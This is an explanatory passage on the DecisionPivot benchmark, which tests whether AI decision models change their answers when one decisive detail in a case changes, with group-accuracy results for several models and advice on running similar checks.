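The most direct way to test whether a decision depends on a factor is to change the factor and see whether the decision changes. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, built 7,800 cases for this purpose, in small groups whose cases mostly differ in one decisive detail. One program worked out each answer, and a second, independently written program checked it.

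In one pair, a shopper wants an item whose price plus shipping is less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The item's price is 476.80. If shipping is 24.03, the total is 500.83 and the answer is yes. If shipping is 24.05, the total is 500.85 and the answer is no. Perplexity Decider, an open-weight model trained for such choices, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. It therefore answered yes to both, and its one correct answer did not come from sound reasoning.

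The benchmark counts a group as correct only if the model gets every case in it right:

Group accuracy = (groups with every answer right) ÷ (all groups)

The researchers tested 40 decision models, which take a case and a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Single cases right | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0 | 86.9 |
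| SL-27B Instant | 86.4 | 75.4 |
| Perplexity Decider | 83.4 | 70.1 |
| Kev 27B | 70.6 | 44.2 |
| Clef 27B | 60.0 | 24.9 |
| Guessing | 39.6 | 16.1 |

Kev got fewer than half the groups right, although its score on single cases looks fair. One set of questions asks whether an edit to an agreement changes the answer for a customer with particular facts. A reader who ignored the facts would get 66.7% of those cases right but only one of the 201 groups. A firm that tested a prompt only on single cases could therefore easily mistake such a reader for a decent one.

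The decisive detail often shifted a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Across 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a higher probability in the case where "yes" was correct 92.3% of the time, but it answered both cases correctly only 74.1% of the time. For Clef, the figures were 78.6% and 25.0%. In the loan study, too, a model could rank applicants well and still put them on the wrong side of a cut-off. Moving the cut-off hardly helped with the yes-or-no pairs, though, as even the best single cut-off raised Perplexity Decider only to 74.2% and Clef to 30.6%. One pair's probabilities may be 0.86 and 0.84 while another's are both close to 0.09, so no single cut-off can separate the cases in both pairs.

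Reasoning helped more. SL-27B AutoThink is the same company's Instant model, except that it writes out its reasoning whenever its first answer has a probability below 0.9. AutoThink got 86.9% of groups right and Instant got 75.4%. On pairs that depended on a total price, the four displayed models that answered without reasoning got at most 5% right, while AutoThink got 57%. The chat model GLM-5.3 went from 81.5% of groups at its lowest reasoning setting to 93.5% at a higher one, although the higher setting also had a larger output limit and different sampling. But on 35 public test sets, reasoning made no real difference. AutoThink scored 58.9 and Instant scored 59.4, on a scale where 0 is chance.

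StartLux built both the benchmark and the two SL-27B models at the top of the table, so other people should repeat the comparison. The cases are computer-generated, and most of the models were specially trained to make decisions, unlike an ordinary student with a rewritten prompt. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't compare a plain prompt with one that lists factors.

A firm can make that comparison with its own cases. It copies 50 of them and, in each copy, changes one detail that should reverse the decision, such as making a wage deposit come from a lending company. It then runs both versions under the old and new prompts. If the student writes a sensible line about income under the new prompt but still gives both versions the same verdict, the line isn't affecting the decision.
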